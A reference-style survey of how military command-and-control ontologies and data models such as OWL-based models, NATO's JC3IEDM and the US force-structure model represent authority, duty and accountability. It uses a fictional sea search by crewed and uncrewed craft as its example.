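# Formal ontologies of military command and control, and how they specify the responsibilities of people and autonomous systems

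## What a model of command and control has to represent

Command and control (C2) is the exercise of authority and direction by a designated commander over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. An ontology of C2 is a formal model, which software can process, of what that activity involves (units, commanders, missions, orders, reports and the relations between them). Armed forces want such models because their planning tools, radios, simulators and uncrewed vehicles come from different makers and store the same facts in different ways. Curts and Campbell (2005), in *Building An Ontology For Command & Control*, give the example of locating an enemy aircraft. One system gives its height above sea level and another its height above the ground, and the position may arrive as latitude and longitude, an arc on a radar sweep or a grid reference. Engineers can write translators between each pair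 of systems, but ten systems then need ninety one-way translators. With a shared model, they need only twenty, one into the model and one out of it for each system.

A shared model of command has to represent what people and units may or must do, as well as their positions, which are easier to represent. For example, it has to include the facts that an officer may give orders to a certain boat, that the boat must report what its crew sees, and that nobody may fire until a particular person has agreed. Military language for such facts is less precise than it looks, and this matters more when some of the parties are machines.

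### Command, control and the order

*ADP 6-0* (2019), the U.S. Army's doctrine manual on the subject, defines command and control separately. Command is the authority that a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment, and it belongs to an individual, never to an organisation or a headquarters. Control is regulating forces to accomplish the mission in line with the commander's intent. The staff, the officers who support the commander's decisions and keep other units informed, helps with control.

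Alberts and Hayes (2006), in *Understanding Command and Control*, distinguish command from control more sharply. In their example of a heated room, command is choosing the desired temperature, and control is translating that choice into switching points and turning the heater on or off as the readings cross them. In a military operation, command sets the initial conditions: the intent, the allocation of roles and resources, and the constraints on action. Control checks whether the effort is on track and adjusts it within the bounds command has set. Alberts and Hayes count even a reassignment of roles or resources in mid-operation as control, and only a change of intent as command.

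The Army regards control as inherent in command, so it has less need of a boundary between them. A modeller needs one because control can pass to a device, such as a thermostat, while a person still chooses the temperature. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, adopt the distinction between command and control because an analyst can locate the boundary in a system where someone has delegated authority. They also value the distinction because it is neutral about who performs each function, so an analyst can describe a change in who does what without first settling whether doctrine allows it.

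Alberts and Hayes accept that intent may come from consultation among several parties, as it often does in a coalition, rather than from a single commander. A model based on their account can therefore describe an arrangement that the Army would call a breach of doctrine, and that would count as a data error in a model based on the Army's account. Which model is better depends on whether the user wants to describe how a force actually works or to check that it is working as it should.

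A mission is a task together with its purpose. Commanders assign missions through orders, which the Army defines as verbal, written or signalled communications that convey instructions from superiors to subordinates. The standard format has five paragraphs: situation, mission, execution, sustainment (supplies and other support), and command and signal. A single order can do several things, among them assigning tasks, allocating resources and delegating authority. For example, telling a boat to search a bay creates a duty, lending it a helicopter moves a resource, and letting its skipper decide when to call off the search transfers the power to make that decision. A program that stores the order as a block of text cannot distinguish these parts, so it cannot check any of them.

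Commander's intent is a short statement of the purpose of an operation and the end state the commander wants. It matters because the Army expects that plans will stop fitting the facts. When that happens, subordinates have a duty to use their initiative within the intent. If time allows, they first try to reach the commander. If they cannot, or if an opportunity is about to vanish, they depart from the order, act, and report when they are able. A model that records only the order therefore omits the conditions under which a subordinate should depart from it. Alberts and Hayes would also include in the intent the degree of risk the commander will accept. They argue that intent has no meaning without it, and they criticise an official definition that made it optional.

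Reports carry information up the chain of command. The Army encourages subordinates, as far as possible, to report what they intend to do and then do it unless the commander specifically forbids it. Commanders also reserve some decisions for themselves, and for those a subordinate has to wait for explicit approval. A model needs to record which rule governs which action, because a program will otherwise apply one rule to everything.

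Commanders delegate authority to deputies, subordinate commanders and staff members according to their judgement of each person's capabilities and experience. Commanders still answer for how that authority is used, because the Army holds that "Commanders are always accountable for what happens or fails to happen in their command."

### Five things that "responsibility" can mean

The same manual restates this rule by saying that commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility. Three paragraphs later, it gives subordinates both responsibility and authority to fulfil the commander's intent. The two statements are compatible only if "responsibility" has a different meaning in each. In the first, it means the commander's obligation to answer for the result, and in the second, it means the subordinates' duty to carry out the intent. Officers switch between these senses without noticing,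 but software needs a separate name for each sense of the word, and there are at least five.

- Authority is the recognised power to give orders or to permit actions.
- Responsibility, where the word stands alone from here on, is the duty to see that a task gets done.
- Accountability is the obligation to answer for acts and omissions, those of subordinates included.
- Liability is exposure to legal sanction or to a duty to compensate.
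- Causal responsibility is having brought an outcome about, whether or not anyone is to blame. A storm can have it.

These can fall on different parties in a single event. Suppose a brigade commander orders an engineer company to clear a road of mines by dawn, and leaves it to the company commander to decide when the road is open. A platoon runs a mine-detecting robot along the route. A faulty software update makes the robot miss one mine, the company commander declares the road open, and a truck drives over the mine. The company commander had the authority to open the road. The platoon had the responsibility for clearing it. The update caused the miss. The company commander answers to the brigade commander for the decision, and the brigade commander answers to the next headquarters up for the whole affair, despite having given that decision away. Liability may rest with the firm that supplied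 the update, if its contract says so, or with nobody. (Criminal law can also reach commanders for their subordinates' crimes, under the doctrine of command responsibility, which has tests of its own.)

Joey Gagnard's opinion column in The Cipher Brief, *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology*, applies the Army's rule to machines. In his account, a commander may delegate control to an autonomous system (a machine that chooses some of its own actions once it has a task) but keeps command and all responsibility for the mission. His example of a low-risk delegation is an order to watch for the enemy inside a defined area.

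This mostly fits Army doctrine, which describes delegating authority to people who are accountable to their commander for how they use it. A machine cannot be accountable in that sense. A human chain of accountability has two links, from subordinate to commander and from commander to superior, but a chain through a machine has only the second. The record therefore omits the people who configured the machine, launched it or wrote its software unless the model includes them.

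### What an ontology adds to a glossary or a database

A glossary lists terms with definitions for people to read. The Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) defines more than 2,500 terms. (The dictionary changes often, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library* now offers a December 2025 edition.) The 2021 entry for accountability covers only the obligation to keep accurate records of property, documents or funds. The Army uses the word much more broadly when it holds a commander accountable for a subordinate's actions. A human reader can work out from the context which sense applies, but a program can do little with the entry except display it.

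A database schema defines the tables and fields that records must fit. It might specify a table of units with a required column for the unit's commander. The software will then reject any record that leaves the column empty, but the schema doesn't define what a commander is or what follows from being one. That information is in the manuals and known to the programmers.

An ontology puts part of that meaning into the model. Curts and Campbell define it as a description of the concepts, objects and relationships in a domain, along with their attributes and the restrictions on them. They advise builders to begin with a vocabulary, sort it into a hierarchy of kinds, and then define how the kinds relate. As a rule of thumb, nouns become objects, verbs become relations, and adjectives and adverbs become attributes.

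A class is a kind of thing, such as "military unit". An instance is a particular thing of that kind, such as Alpha Company. A relation, such as "belongs to", links things. The basic unit of information is a statement with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Alpha Company belongs to First Battalion".

The most widely used language for such models is OWL, the Web Ontology Language, which is based on formal logic and which the World Wide Web Consortium standardised in 2004. Besides plain statements, a modeller can write general rules in OWL, for instance that whatever commands a unit is a person and that no person is a vessel.

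A reasoner is a program that works out the consequences of such statements and detects contradictions among them. If the statements include that a platoon belongs to a company, that the company belongs to a battalion, and that belonging carries over from one step to the next, the reasoner derives that the platoon belongs to the battalion. If somebody enters an uncrewed vessel as the commander of a unit, the reasoner derives that the vessel must be a person, which contradicts the rule about vessels, and reports an inconsistency.

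Unlike an ordinary database, OWL treats a fact that nobody has stated as unknown, not false. This is called the open-world assumption. For example, a rule might state that every patrol has exactly one commander. If a patrol is recorded without a commander, a database with a compulsory commander field would reject the record, but an OWL reasoner would accept it and infer that the patrol has a commander whose name is missing. If two commanders are named, the reasoner infers that both names belong to the same person, unless they are declared to be different people.

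OWL does not treat a missing fact as false. This suits intelligence work, where evidence is often missing, but it works badly for permissions. If nobody has recorded permission to fire, OWL leaves open whether permission exists and does not treat it as refused. Gaps in an organisation are hard to find for the same reason. Alberts and Hayes propose judging a command arrangement partly by whether all the necessary roles are filled, and a reasoner cannot determine this from a list that may be incomplete. Developers can solve the problem by declaring the list complete or by adding a separate check that treats whatever is missing as false. It is worth checking whether the developers of any model said to enforce a rule have done either.

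OWL's relations also join only two things at a time, which makes accountability awkward to represent. The Army holds subordinates accountable to their commanders for the use of delegated authority, and in the same sentence holds commanders "solely" accountable for what those subordinates do. These claims contradict each other if accountability relates only a person to an event. They are consistent if it relates the person who answers, the person they answer to, and what they answer for. The subordinate answers to the commander for how they used the authority, and the commander answers to a superior for the subordinate's actions. Modellers therefore represent each accountability as its own instance, linked to all three elements. Permissions need the same treatment, since a permission has a giver, a receiver, an action and usually a time limit.

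An upper-level ontology is a small model of very general categories under which builders of military models can place their own, more specific ones. The general categories usually include object, process and role. A patrol boat is an object, a search is a process, and commander is a role, a position that an officer takes up and can later give up while remaining the same person.

Some of Curts and Campbell's own examples go wrong for lack of such categories. They make "designation of an objective" a subclass of operational control, reasoning that every such designation is an element of operational control. That makes it a part of operational control, but a subclass must be a kind of it. Operational control is an authority that a commander may hold for months, while designating an objective is an act that may take a minute. If the model kept authorities and processes strictly apart, a reasoner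 would detect the error, because the class could have no members. Elsewhere they call "electronic jamming" a specific type of squadron and then enter it as a single instance, with room for one commanding officer.

OWL statements describe what is the case, and neither OWL nor the usual upper-level categories include a built-in way to express that someone may or must do something. Anyone modeling orders has to add permission and duty, and projects do this in quite different ways.

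### A search at sea

This reference applies very different kinds of models to the same small, fictitious mission. A motor launch that may be laying mines has disappeared into a stretch of coastal water. A naval commander has two craft to find it, a crewed boat and an uncrewed vessel that steers itself once it has a task. Both carry a gun. The commander's intent is to establish by nightfall whether the launch is in the search area, without harming other traffic. A staff officer ashore drafts the order and receives the reports.

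| Party | May | Must |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Give orders to both craft; permit the use of force | State the intent; decide on each request to use force |
| Staff officer | Move the line between the two halves of the search area, in the commander's name | Keep track of all reports; pass any request to use force straight to the commander |
| Crewed boat, under its skipper | Choose its own track; redirect the uncrewed vessel within the search area | Search the eastern half; report every contact to the staff officer within five minutes |
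| Uncrewed vessel | Choose its own track | Search the western half; stay inside the search area; report every contact to the staff officer within five minutes |

Neither craft may use force without the commander's permission, which must name the target and expires after thirty minutes. If the radio fails, there is no permission. The example leaves out self-defence, which real rules of engagement (the orders that govern when forces may fire) usually treat separately.

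This small mission contains most of the difficulties described so far. The staff officer exercises control in Alberts and Hayes's sense when moving the line between the two halves. Only the commander can decide to seize the launch instead of merely finding it, because that would change the intent. The rule on force works only if an absent permission is treated as a refusal, which OWL does not do by itself.

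Suppose also that the uncrewed vessel sights the launch just as the launch is leaving the search area, and that the radio is down. Under Army doctrine, a human skipper would be expected to weigh the commander's intent against the letter of the order, and perhaps to follow the launch. The uncrewed vessel has an unqualified instruction to stay inside the area. Someone has to decide beforehand whether the intent overrides that instruction, and put the decision into the model.

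Four questions, put to each model in turn, bring out how much of such a mission it can hold.

A model must first represent who may give orders. In the example, the commander may give orders, the staff officer may do so on one point and in the commander's name, and the skipper may give orders to the uncrewed vessel within limits. A chart of which unit is subordinate to which cannot show the staff officer's power or the limits on the skipper's.

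The second is who must act. Each craft has half the area to search. A model can attach the uncrewed vessel's duty to the vessel itself or to the person who set it going, and the choice affects what happens when the duty goes unmet.

The model also has to represent what information flows, from whom to whom and by when, including contact reports, requests to use force and the permissions that come back. An autonomous system can gain influence here that nobody meant to give it. Richard and colleagues point out that a software agent that selects its own sources also determines what information reaches the commander, and so holds a kind of decision right. The uncrewed vessel does something similar when it picks its own track, because its route determines which water the commander learns about last.

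Finally, a model has to represent who answers for the result. According to Richard and colleagues, Alberts and Hayes describe any approach to command and control along three dimensions: who decides what, who communicates with whom, and who knows what. None of these covers who answers for the result. If the uncrewed vessel fires on a fishing boat, the commander answers to a superior, as doctrine requires. But the skipper may have redirected the vessel an hour earlier, the staff officer may have drafted an ambiguous order, and a technician may have loaded the wrong chart. An inquiry can determine their shares of responsibility only if the model records who did each of these things and on whose authority.

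## Who commands whom as data: NATO's JC3IEDM and the US force-structure model

Two large data models already contain much of what such an inquiry would need. NATO armies built JC3IEDM to pass orders and reports between their command systems, and the U.S. Department of Defense built its force-structure model to keep a single agreed description of its own organisation. The designers used database tables and tree diagrams rather than OWL, but they still had to decide what kinds of things a force contains and how command connects them. The two models stop being able to describe the example mission at different points.

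### A common language for allied command systems

NATO's armies acquired their command and control systems separately, so two national headquarters in the same operation could not exchange orders or unit positions without translating between their databases. In 1998 the project managers for these systems in Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States founded the Multilateral Interoperability Programme (MIP), a voluntary body that had 25 member nations by 2006.

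Gerz, Loaiza and Chaum (2006), in *An Object-Oriented XML Schema for the MIP Joint Command, Control, and Consultation*, give a reason for a shared model besides having fewer translators to write. A translation between two models is exact only if two groups happen to have built the same model, which Gerz and colleagues think is improbable. Any other translation is incomplete or ambiguous, and users stop trusting the data they receive. Agreeing on a file format such as XML does not solve this, because two systems can exchange readable files and still attach different meanings to the fields.

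MIP has no power over how a nation builds its own system, so it standardises only the information exchanged between systems. Its shared model is the Joint Consultation, Command and Control Information Exchange Data Model (JC3IEDM). *The Future of the JC3IEDM* (Gerz, 2010) presents it as a lingua franca, with each nation keeping its own database and writing one mapping between that database and the shared model. The JC3IEDM grew out of an earlier design called the Generic Hub, which became a model for land forces in 1999 and later expanded to cover joint operations. MIP published edition 3.0 in December 2005, and NATO ratified the model as a standardisation agreement, STANAG 5525.

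### Objects, actions and reports

JC3IEDM is an entity-relationship model, the usual kind of design for a database. Each entity becomes a table, and relationships connect rows in one table to rows in another. The top-level diagram that Gerz and colleagues reproduce has fifteen independent entities, whose records can be identified without reference to any other record. Seven of these matter most for command.

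An OBJECT-ITEM is a particular thing, such as one patrol boat with its hull number. An OBJECT-TYPE is a kind of thing, such as a model of patrol boat, and every item must have a type. Both cover organisations, persons, materiel (equipment and supplies), facilities and features. A feature can be a hill, a weather front or a boundary a staff has drawn on a map. Items and types resemble the instances and classes of an ontology, but in JC3IEDM a type is itself a row of data. A staff can therefore add a new model of boat without changing the schema, but the database will not infer anything about a boat from its type unless a programmer has written code for it.

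The same tables hold friendly, neutral and enemy objects, and a separate status shows which each one is. Written rules exclude meaningless entries that the table structure alone would allow. Gerz gives the example of a rule against assigning a hostility status to a geographic or weather feature. In 2010 he proposed writing such rules in a formal constraint language so that software could check them.

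CAPABILITY is what an object can do. *Entity Definitions*, the glossary of a U.S. Army data model that took definitions from the Generic Hub, defines a capability as the aptitude, capacity or proficiency of a battlefield object to carry out a specific action. In the Army model, a type of facility has a norm, the capability considered typical of its kind, while a particular facility has an estimate made by a named organisation at a particular time. A commander who plans with the norm will overestimate what a harbour can do if its cranes have broken down. LOCATION is the point, line, area or volume that an item occupies.

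REPORTING-DATA records the source of a piece of information, the time of the report, the time for which the information holds, and its validity. Two headquarters can therefore report different positions for one launch, and the database can keep both without contradiction. People apparently also misused the entity for grouping information, since Gerz lists an end to this misuse among the benefits of his proposed redesign.

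RULE-OF-ENGAGEMENT gives a rule on the use of force its own record, with an identifier that other records can cite. The record consists of text and codes for a person to read or for a program written to apply the rule. Sending the record to another nation's system does not by itself make that system block a forbidden engagement.

An ACTION is anything that a force does or plans, and also events that merely happen. The links around it do the work of an order. Suppose a division orders an engineer company to repair a bridge so that a tank battalion can cross a river. In the Army glossary's terms, the repair and the crossing are two ACTIONs. An ACTION-RESOURCE record ties the engineer company to the repair, and an ACTION-OBJECTIVE record ties the bridge to it as the thing the repair is directed at. An ACTION-ASSOCIATION then connects the actions to each other. The glossary lists several possible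 connections:

- one action must not start before another is complete;
- one action supports another and takes place at the same time;
- two actions must finish together;
- one action is part of another, or modifies it;
- one action takes place in order to make another possible.

Here the staff would record both that the crossing must wait for the repair and that the repair is meant to make the crossing possible. The second link represents a little of the commander's intent. If the battalion finds a ford upstream, a program that follows this link can alert the staff that the crossing no longer needs the repair.

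JC3IEDM kept the resource and objective entities, which appear in the chart of edition 3.1 that Gerz shows. It also gained entities for the order itself. The 2006 diagram has no top-level entity for an order, but Gerz's list for edition 3.0.2, part of the package MIP approved in October 2009, has nineteen independent entities, including PLAN-ORDER and separate entities for the headings and text of its parts. Battle Management Language, a later effort to write machine-readable orders, drew on this vocabulary.

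### What replaced JC3IEDM

By then the model had become hard to maintain. Gerz counts 149 entities in the land-forces version of MIP's first release and 273 in edition 3.0.2. National experts sent in change proposals as Word documents, and a small core group applied the approved ones by hand. The model also had database-specific features that were poorly suited to other uses. Gerz proposed a version in the Unified Modeling Language, a standard notation for software design, from which programs would generate the database tables, XML formats and OWL files.

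The successor to JC3IEDM is the MIP Information Model (MIM), a reference vocabulary for a family of exchange specifications. MIP released version 5.3 of the model in July 2025 and has proposed it to NATO as STANAG 5643. The specification that nations build into their systems, MIP 4.5, appeared in May 2025 as part of Federated Mission Networking, NATO's framework for connecting coalition networks. MIP has scheduled the next version for 2027.

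JC3IEDM can also store relationships between pairs of objects, chiefly to show which units are under which headquarters for a given operation. A relationship can have a label such as "operational control", but the label does not specify what the headquarters may do with the unit, whether its control extends to the companies inside the unit, or what happens to the previous commander's authority. Officers interpret these points using doctrine and habit, and they do not all interpret them the same way.

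### Terms that each service read differently

U.S. joint doctrine sorts authority over forces into levels. The widest is combatant command authority (COCOM), held by the heads of the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct forces from several services in one region or for one function. It includes the power to convene courts-martial, direct logistics and assign subordinate commanders. Operational control (OPCON) is part of COCOM and covers directing operations and joint training, organising the force and suspending subordinate commanders from duty. Tactical control (TACON) is part of OPCON and is limited to directing movements and manoeuvres locally to accomplish a mission. Administrative control (ADCON) is separate and covers a service's duties towards its own units, such as organising, equipping and training them.

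In *Global Force Management Data Initiative (GFM DI) Implementation* (2011), a manual for everyone who keeps data on the structure of U.S. forces, the Department of Defense complains that some basic concepts are "weighted with conventional meanings at odds with their official definitions". Administrative control (ADCON) was the worst case. It covers a complicated set of functions tied to twelve responsibilities in federal law, and the services and joint commands neither defined nor divided these functions consistently. Ordinary organisation charts made things worse, since a line between two boxes might stand for command, supply or just the location of an office. Two systems could therefore read the same chart and give different answers about who controls a battalion.

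The Department's remedy was the Organizational and Force Structure Construct, a model with thirteen rules. It governs how systems exchange data on the force, but not the conduct of operations. Its definitions are stricter than officers are used to because, as the Department observes, the machines that use the data lack human judgement.

### Organisations, billets and the rule that finds the leader

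The model consists of organisational elements and links between them. An element is a point at which people, equipment or smaller elements come together under a leader. The links arrange the elements in a tree, in which each has exactly one parent at a time for any given kind of command relationship. A unit is an element together with everything beneath it. Headquarters often link the same elements differently for a new operation, which forms different units, but the elements themselves hardly change. Every element and link has a start time and an end time. When an arrangement ends, the keeper of the data sets its end time instead of deleting it, so a program can rebuild the tree as it stood on any past date.

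The smallest element is the billet, a post for one person. It specifies the grade and skills required but doesn't include the person. If Staff Sergeant Smith commands a tank, a personnel system holds her record and connects it to the billet of tank commander. Likewise, a logistics system connects a particular tank, identified by its serial number, to the crew that an organisation chart authorises. The central servers hold only authorisations, which change slowly, and the Department compares them to a phone book. A person may hold only one military billet, though a reservist can also hold a civilian one.

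The first rule is that every organisation has a leader. To apply this rule, the designer of a unit adds an "is-led-by" link from each element to the billet that leads it by default. The billet can be anywhere in the tree, such as in a headquarters two levels down, and can lead several elements. For example, the commander of U.S. Northern Command also commands NORAD, the U.S.-Canadian air defence command, and appears as the leader of both.

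A program derives the chain of command from these links. It walks up the tree from any element, finds the leader of each element it passes, and records that each leader reports to the next one up. If the same billet leads two successive elements, the program drops the duplicate, since nobody reports to themselves. The second rule requires the result to be a single unambiguous chain, and the Department gives an example of how easily a chart can break this rule. Suppose a designer files a colonel's office under a unit that a captain leads, because that unit handles the office's supplies. The program gets the right answer if it starts from the top of the tree, but if it starts from the captain's unit, it shows the colonel reporting to the captain. The designer must move the office, because the tree should contain only leadership relationships and this one is logistical.

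The model uses the same is-led-by link for leaders who command and leaders who do not. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, for example, leads the Joint Chiefs but does not command them. Readers therefore cannot infer from the link that a leader has the power to issue orders.

The Department also distinguishes organisations from roles. It defines a role more narrowly than the upper-level ontologies do, as a requirement for a link whose lower end is still open. A destroyer always needs an officer of the deck, but no particular billet always fills the position, so the model has an open place labelled "officer of the deck", perhaps specifying that any ship's officer may fill it. When a lieutenant takes the watch, the system links her billet to that place until the watch ends. The Department found people treating such roles as organisations. For example, the ground combat element of a Marine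 expeditionary unit looks like a battalion on a chart, but it is a role that a real battalion fills for one deployment.

### Administrative and operational control as formal relations

The Department created a substitute for ADCON instead of trying to formalise it directly. The substitute, called ADMIN (short for default administrative leadership), represents the structure that a service gives itself. Software distinguishes the declared link, "has-admin-default" or HAD, from the ADMIN relation that follows from it. The first logical rule for HAD is HAD(x, y) → ADMIN(x, y), which means that if x has a HAD link to y, then x has the ADMIN relation to y. ADMIN also carries down through successive links, so if a division has it over a brigade and the brigade has it over a battalion, the division has it over the battalion too. Every billet and every authorised vehicle must connect through HAD links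 to the top of the Department or to a state's National Guard. Each connects by only one path, so a program that follows these links can count the whole force without counting any billet or vehicle twice.

The second default relation, C2DEF (for "command and control default"), represents the routine operational arrangement where it differs from the administrative one. A destroyer's officers belong administratively to departments such as engineering and supply. At battle stations, the ship is instead organised into a pilot house, a combat information centre and damage-control parties. C2DEF records this structure, including its fifteen officer roles.

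By default, the levels of authority form a chain in which ADMIN implies C2DEF, C2DEF implies OPCON, and OPCON implies TACON. If nobody has recorded an operational commander for a unit, the software assumes the administrative superior fills that role. An OWL reasoner would treat the operational commander as unknown, and a conventional database would return nothing. The Department's choice reflects usual practice, since administrative and operational leaders are mostly the same people below the highest levels.

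A headquarters departs from the default by declaring its own link. When the Secretary of Defense assigns a brigade to a combatant command, one link at the top extends COCOM down the ADMIN tree to every military billet in the brigade. COCOM does not extend to civilians, because the manual defines assigned forces as uniformed military personnel. If a battalion is to stay behind, a second kind of link keeps COCOM from extending to it. A declared relation also overrides an inherited or implied relation of the same type.

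### One unit, several commanders

In the Department's model, one unit can be in several command relationships at once, and usually is. The manual defines unity of command to mean that two commanders may not exercise the same command relationship over the same force at the same time, but different relationships may coexist.

The manual works through a case with lettered units, which are given invented names here. A transport company belongs administratively to the 1st Regiment. The Secretary has assigned it to a western combatant command through the 2nd Brigade, so the western commander holds COCOM. For a few months the company is also under the OPCON of the 3rd Brigade, which belongs to an eastern combatant command. It now has three superiors of different kinds. The regiment accounts for its people and vehicles, the 3rd Brigade directs its operations, and the western commander keeps the authorities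 that go with assignment, including the power to convene courts-martial, though the company may be working on another continent. If the 3rd Brigade then places the company under the TACON of an infantry battalion, the battalion becomes a fourth superior and directs its movements, while the brigade retains everything else in OPCON. When the loan ends, the temporary links expire and the older ones apply again automatically.

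General support, in which a unit helps a whole force rather than one part of it, is the only exception to the ban on duplicates. A unit may be in general support of several others at once, but in direct support of only one.

The rules do not resolve every case. A unit may have one parent under ADMIN and another under C2DEF. If an outside headquarters takes OPCON, operational control can reach the same element by two paths. The Department concedes that this contradiction "is not resolvable without human intervention".

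The logical formulas express the rules less accurately than the English text around them. The Department intended the formulas to make the rules rigorous enough for machines, but the one for unity of command states that if x has a certain relation to y, then no z has that relation to y. Nothing requires z to differ from x, so taken literally the formula forbids anyone to command anything. The formulas for overriding have a less obvious fault. One of them states that if x has ADMIN over y and z has C2DEF over y, then z has C2DEF over y. This is always true, because the conclusion is one of the conditions, and it does not withdraw the C2DEF that x holds by default. A reasoner that used only the formulas would find two holders of C2DEF and report a contradiction in the situation that the overriding rule was meant to settle.

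Standard logic, including OWL, cannot express defaults directly, because a default is a conclusion that a later fact may cancel, and in standard logic adding a fact never cancels a conclusion that followed without it. The Department's model works because programs walk the tree and apply the exceptions in the right order. An OWL ontology needs some other way to handle exceptions to default command relationships, such as a program that removes the default before the reasoner runs.

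### The search at sea in both models

Neither model covers all of the example mission, in which a crewed boat and an uncrewed vessel look for a launch that may be laying mines.

| Part of the mission | JC3IEDM | U.S. force-structure model |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed boat | An item of materiel, with its crew as an organisation | A crew element, with a billet for each member |
| Uncrewed vessel | An item of materiel | Equipment attached to some element |
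| Duty to search each half | Two ACTIONs, both part of one search | No place |
| Skipper's power to redirect the uncrewed vessel | A labelled link between objects | Tactical control over the element that holds the vessel |
| Staff officer's power to move the dividing line | Only the line's new position | No place |
| Contact reports | LOCATION with REPORTING-DATA | No place |
| Permission to use force | RULE-OF-ENGAGEMENT | No place |

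In JC3IEDM the uncrewed vessel can take part in a task. *Entity Definitions* uses identical wording for organisations, persons and materiel, each of which may be "used, excluded from use, being used, or having been used" in an action. The western search can therefore list the uncrewed vessel as its only resource, just as the eastern search lists the boat's crew. However, listing something as a resource does not assign it a duty. This hardly matters for the crew, because every reader of the record knows that sailors must carry out the orders they receive. For the vessel, the record does not state who is responsible for making sure the western half is searched. A careful staff officer would add the section that operates the vessel as a second resource, but the definition of a resource does not require this.

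The Army definitions are stricter about judgements. An estimate of how far an action has progressed must come from an organisation. If the vessel calculates that it has covered sixty per cent of its half, the database has to attribute the figure to the section that operates the vessel. Attributing the figure to a human organisation helps establish accountability, but it also hides the fact that no person looked at the water.

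The rule on force shows that a relation between actions can resemble a permission without working as one. A staff officer might enter "commander decides" and "fire on the launch" as two actions and link them so that the second may not begin before the first is complete. The order of events would be right, but a refusal also completes the decision, so the link would then let the firing go ahead. Recording the guns as resources excluded from the search would be safer, because the prohibition would stand until someone changed the record. The staff would still need software to enforce the exclusion and restore it after thirty minutes.

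The U.S. model is much clearer about who commands the boat but is harder to apply to the uncrewed vessel. It defines a crew as an element for operating a piece of equipment that needs people to run it and also transports them. An uncrewed vessel doesn't transport its operators, so it has no crew element even if a team steers it from shore. The Department applies the same test to a towed howitzer, which has no crew element because its gunners ride in the truck that pulls it. The vessel is thus an item of authorised equipment, and the designer must attach it to either the billet of the person who operates it or a small element created for the purpose. It can't hold a billet, fill a role or appear in the chain of command.

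If the designer creates the small element and gives the boat's crew TACON over it, the skipper can direct the vessel's movements, roughly as the example intends. But this declared TACON replaces the one implied by the commander's OPCON, so the commander loses direct control of the vessel's movements, which the commander keeps in the example. The designer can restore it by also declaring TACON from the commander's element to the boat, because declared TACON passes along a chain of TACON links, here from commander to boat to vessel. None of these links can record the limit on the skipper's power, that the vessel must stay within the search area.

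The rule that identifies a leader has a gap at the same point. Its short form requires a leader for every organisation except groupings that exist only to join another unit, but the detailed text requires one only for elements that have people authorised somewhere beneath them. An element that contains the uncrewed vessel and no billets therefore need not have a leader. In 2011 such an element would mostly have been a store of spare vehicles, so the exemption was harmless, but today it could be a working squadron of uncrewed boats. A program searching for the person in charge would have to go up to the parent element, whose leader may have had nothing to do with launching the boats.

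### Whether either model can state who answers

In the U.S. manual, an element is "accountable" if it has authorised people or equipment somewhere beneath it. This is the property-book sense of the word, which the Department's dictionary also gives. The sense in the glossary is wider, because command authority there includes accountability for the successful completion of missions. The Department modelled the authority in that definition as relations with rules, but did not do the same for the accountability.

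Even so, the chain of command supplies two of the three parts of a statement of accountability, who is accountable and to whom. The time stamps let an analyst recover both for any past date, provided that the personnel records show who held each billet. The third part, what the person is accountable for, is missing because the force-structure model contains no missions or events.

If the uncrewed vessel fires on a fishing boat, JC3IEDM can record the firing as an ACTION, the vessel as its resource, the fishing boat's position, and the source and time of the report. A link between an organisation and the action could be labelled with a word such as "responsible", but it would join only those two things and would not identify the superior to whom the organisation must explain itself.

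A program could combine the two databases by taking the record of the firing from one, finding in the other the element that held the vessel at that moment, looking up its leader, and following the reporting links upward. This would apply the Army's rule that commanders are always accountable for what happens in their command. The two databases would need common identifiers for units, and the temporary relationships (OPCON, TACON and support) would have to come from the field systems, because the central servers do not keep them.

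The result would be a list of everyone above the vessel. The Department requires a single path from any billet to the President, so the list would always end with the President and omit anyone off that path. The staff officer who drafted the ambiguous order has a billet but no is-led-by link to either craft. The technician who loaded the wrong chart may be a civilian, in which case COCOM does not cover the post. If a contractor wrote the software, the firm is not in the tree, because the Department planned to keep corporations in a separate registry.

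## The Core C2 Ontology and the Joint Doctrine Ontology

Both of those data models leave most of the meaning of "command" to manuals and to the programs that read the tables. Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, and various co-authors have tried to put that meaning into the model itself. They take terms from military doctrine, sort them under a few very general categories, and give each one a definition that a reasoner can use.

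### Choosing the terms

Smith, Miettinen and Mandrick (2009), in *The Ontology of Command and Control (C2)*, proposed a small core ontology for the U.S. Department of Defense. It would contain only terms that apply on land, at sea, in the air and in cyberspace, and in everything from disaster relief to high-intensity war. Specialists in a field such as intelligence would define their own terms as extensions of the core ones, so that two specialist ontologies would share a parent term wherever they overlapped.

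To find the terms, Smith and colleagues compared three models of command that the services already taught. The Air Force had the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). The Marine Corps described command as direction sent to subordinate commanders and control as the information that comes back, which shows the commander how the situation differs from the goals. The Army's targeting manual had a staff decide which targets matter, detect them, strike them and assess the result. Smith and colleagues found the same sequence in all three models and sorted a sample of candidate terms under six components of C2.

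| Component | Candidate terms |
|---|---|
| Situational awareness | Area of influence, area of interest, area of operations, operational environment |
| Planning and analysis | Act of planning, act of analysis, act of visualization, military objective |
| Operations and tasks | Operation, mission, engagement, essential task |
| Force structure | Act of organizing; military, criminal, humanitarian and governmental organization |
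| Deciding and directing | Act of deciding, decision point, guidance, directive, fragmentary order |
| Assessment | Act of assessment, phase line, effect, end state, situation report |

The match between the three models is weaker evidence than it looks. Richard and colleagues note that the OODA loop is open to many interpretations, which is partly why NATO developed its own cycle of collecting, decision-making and effecting around a connecting function. Such a loose scheme will fit almost any purposeful activity, and Smith and colleagues say that C2 occurs in every serious human endeavour.

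The 27 terms cover four kinds of organisation, one of them criminal, but there is no term for a commander, authority, responsibility or a machine that acts. The paper's text lists eight terms that belong to command, including delegation and intent, but only "guidance" and "operation" appear in the table. Three of the four terms it lists for control appear there. The table was only a sample, so the other terms may have been intended for later. But the omission also follows from the sources, because a diagram of a cycle shows steps and flows of information and leaves implicit that whoever carries out the steps has the right to command.

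*Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers work with robots, includes another doctrine's account of command, which starts with the commander. That account lists three things a commander has (responsibility, authority and accountability) and two things a commander does (make decisions and lead). The 2009 sample covers decision-making but not responsibility, authority or accountability.

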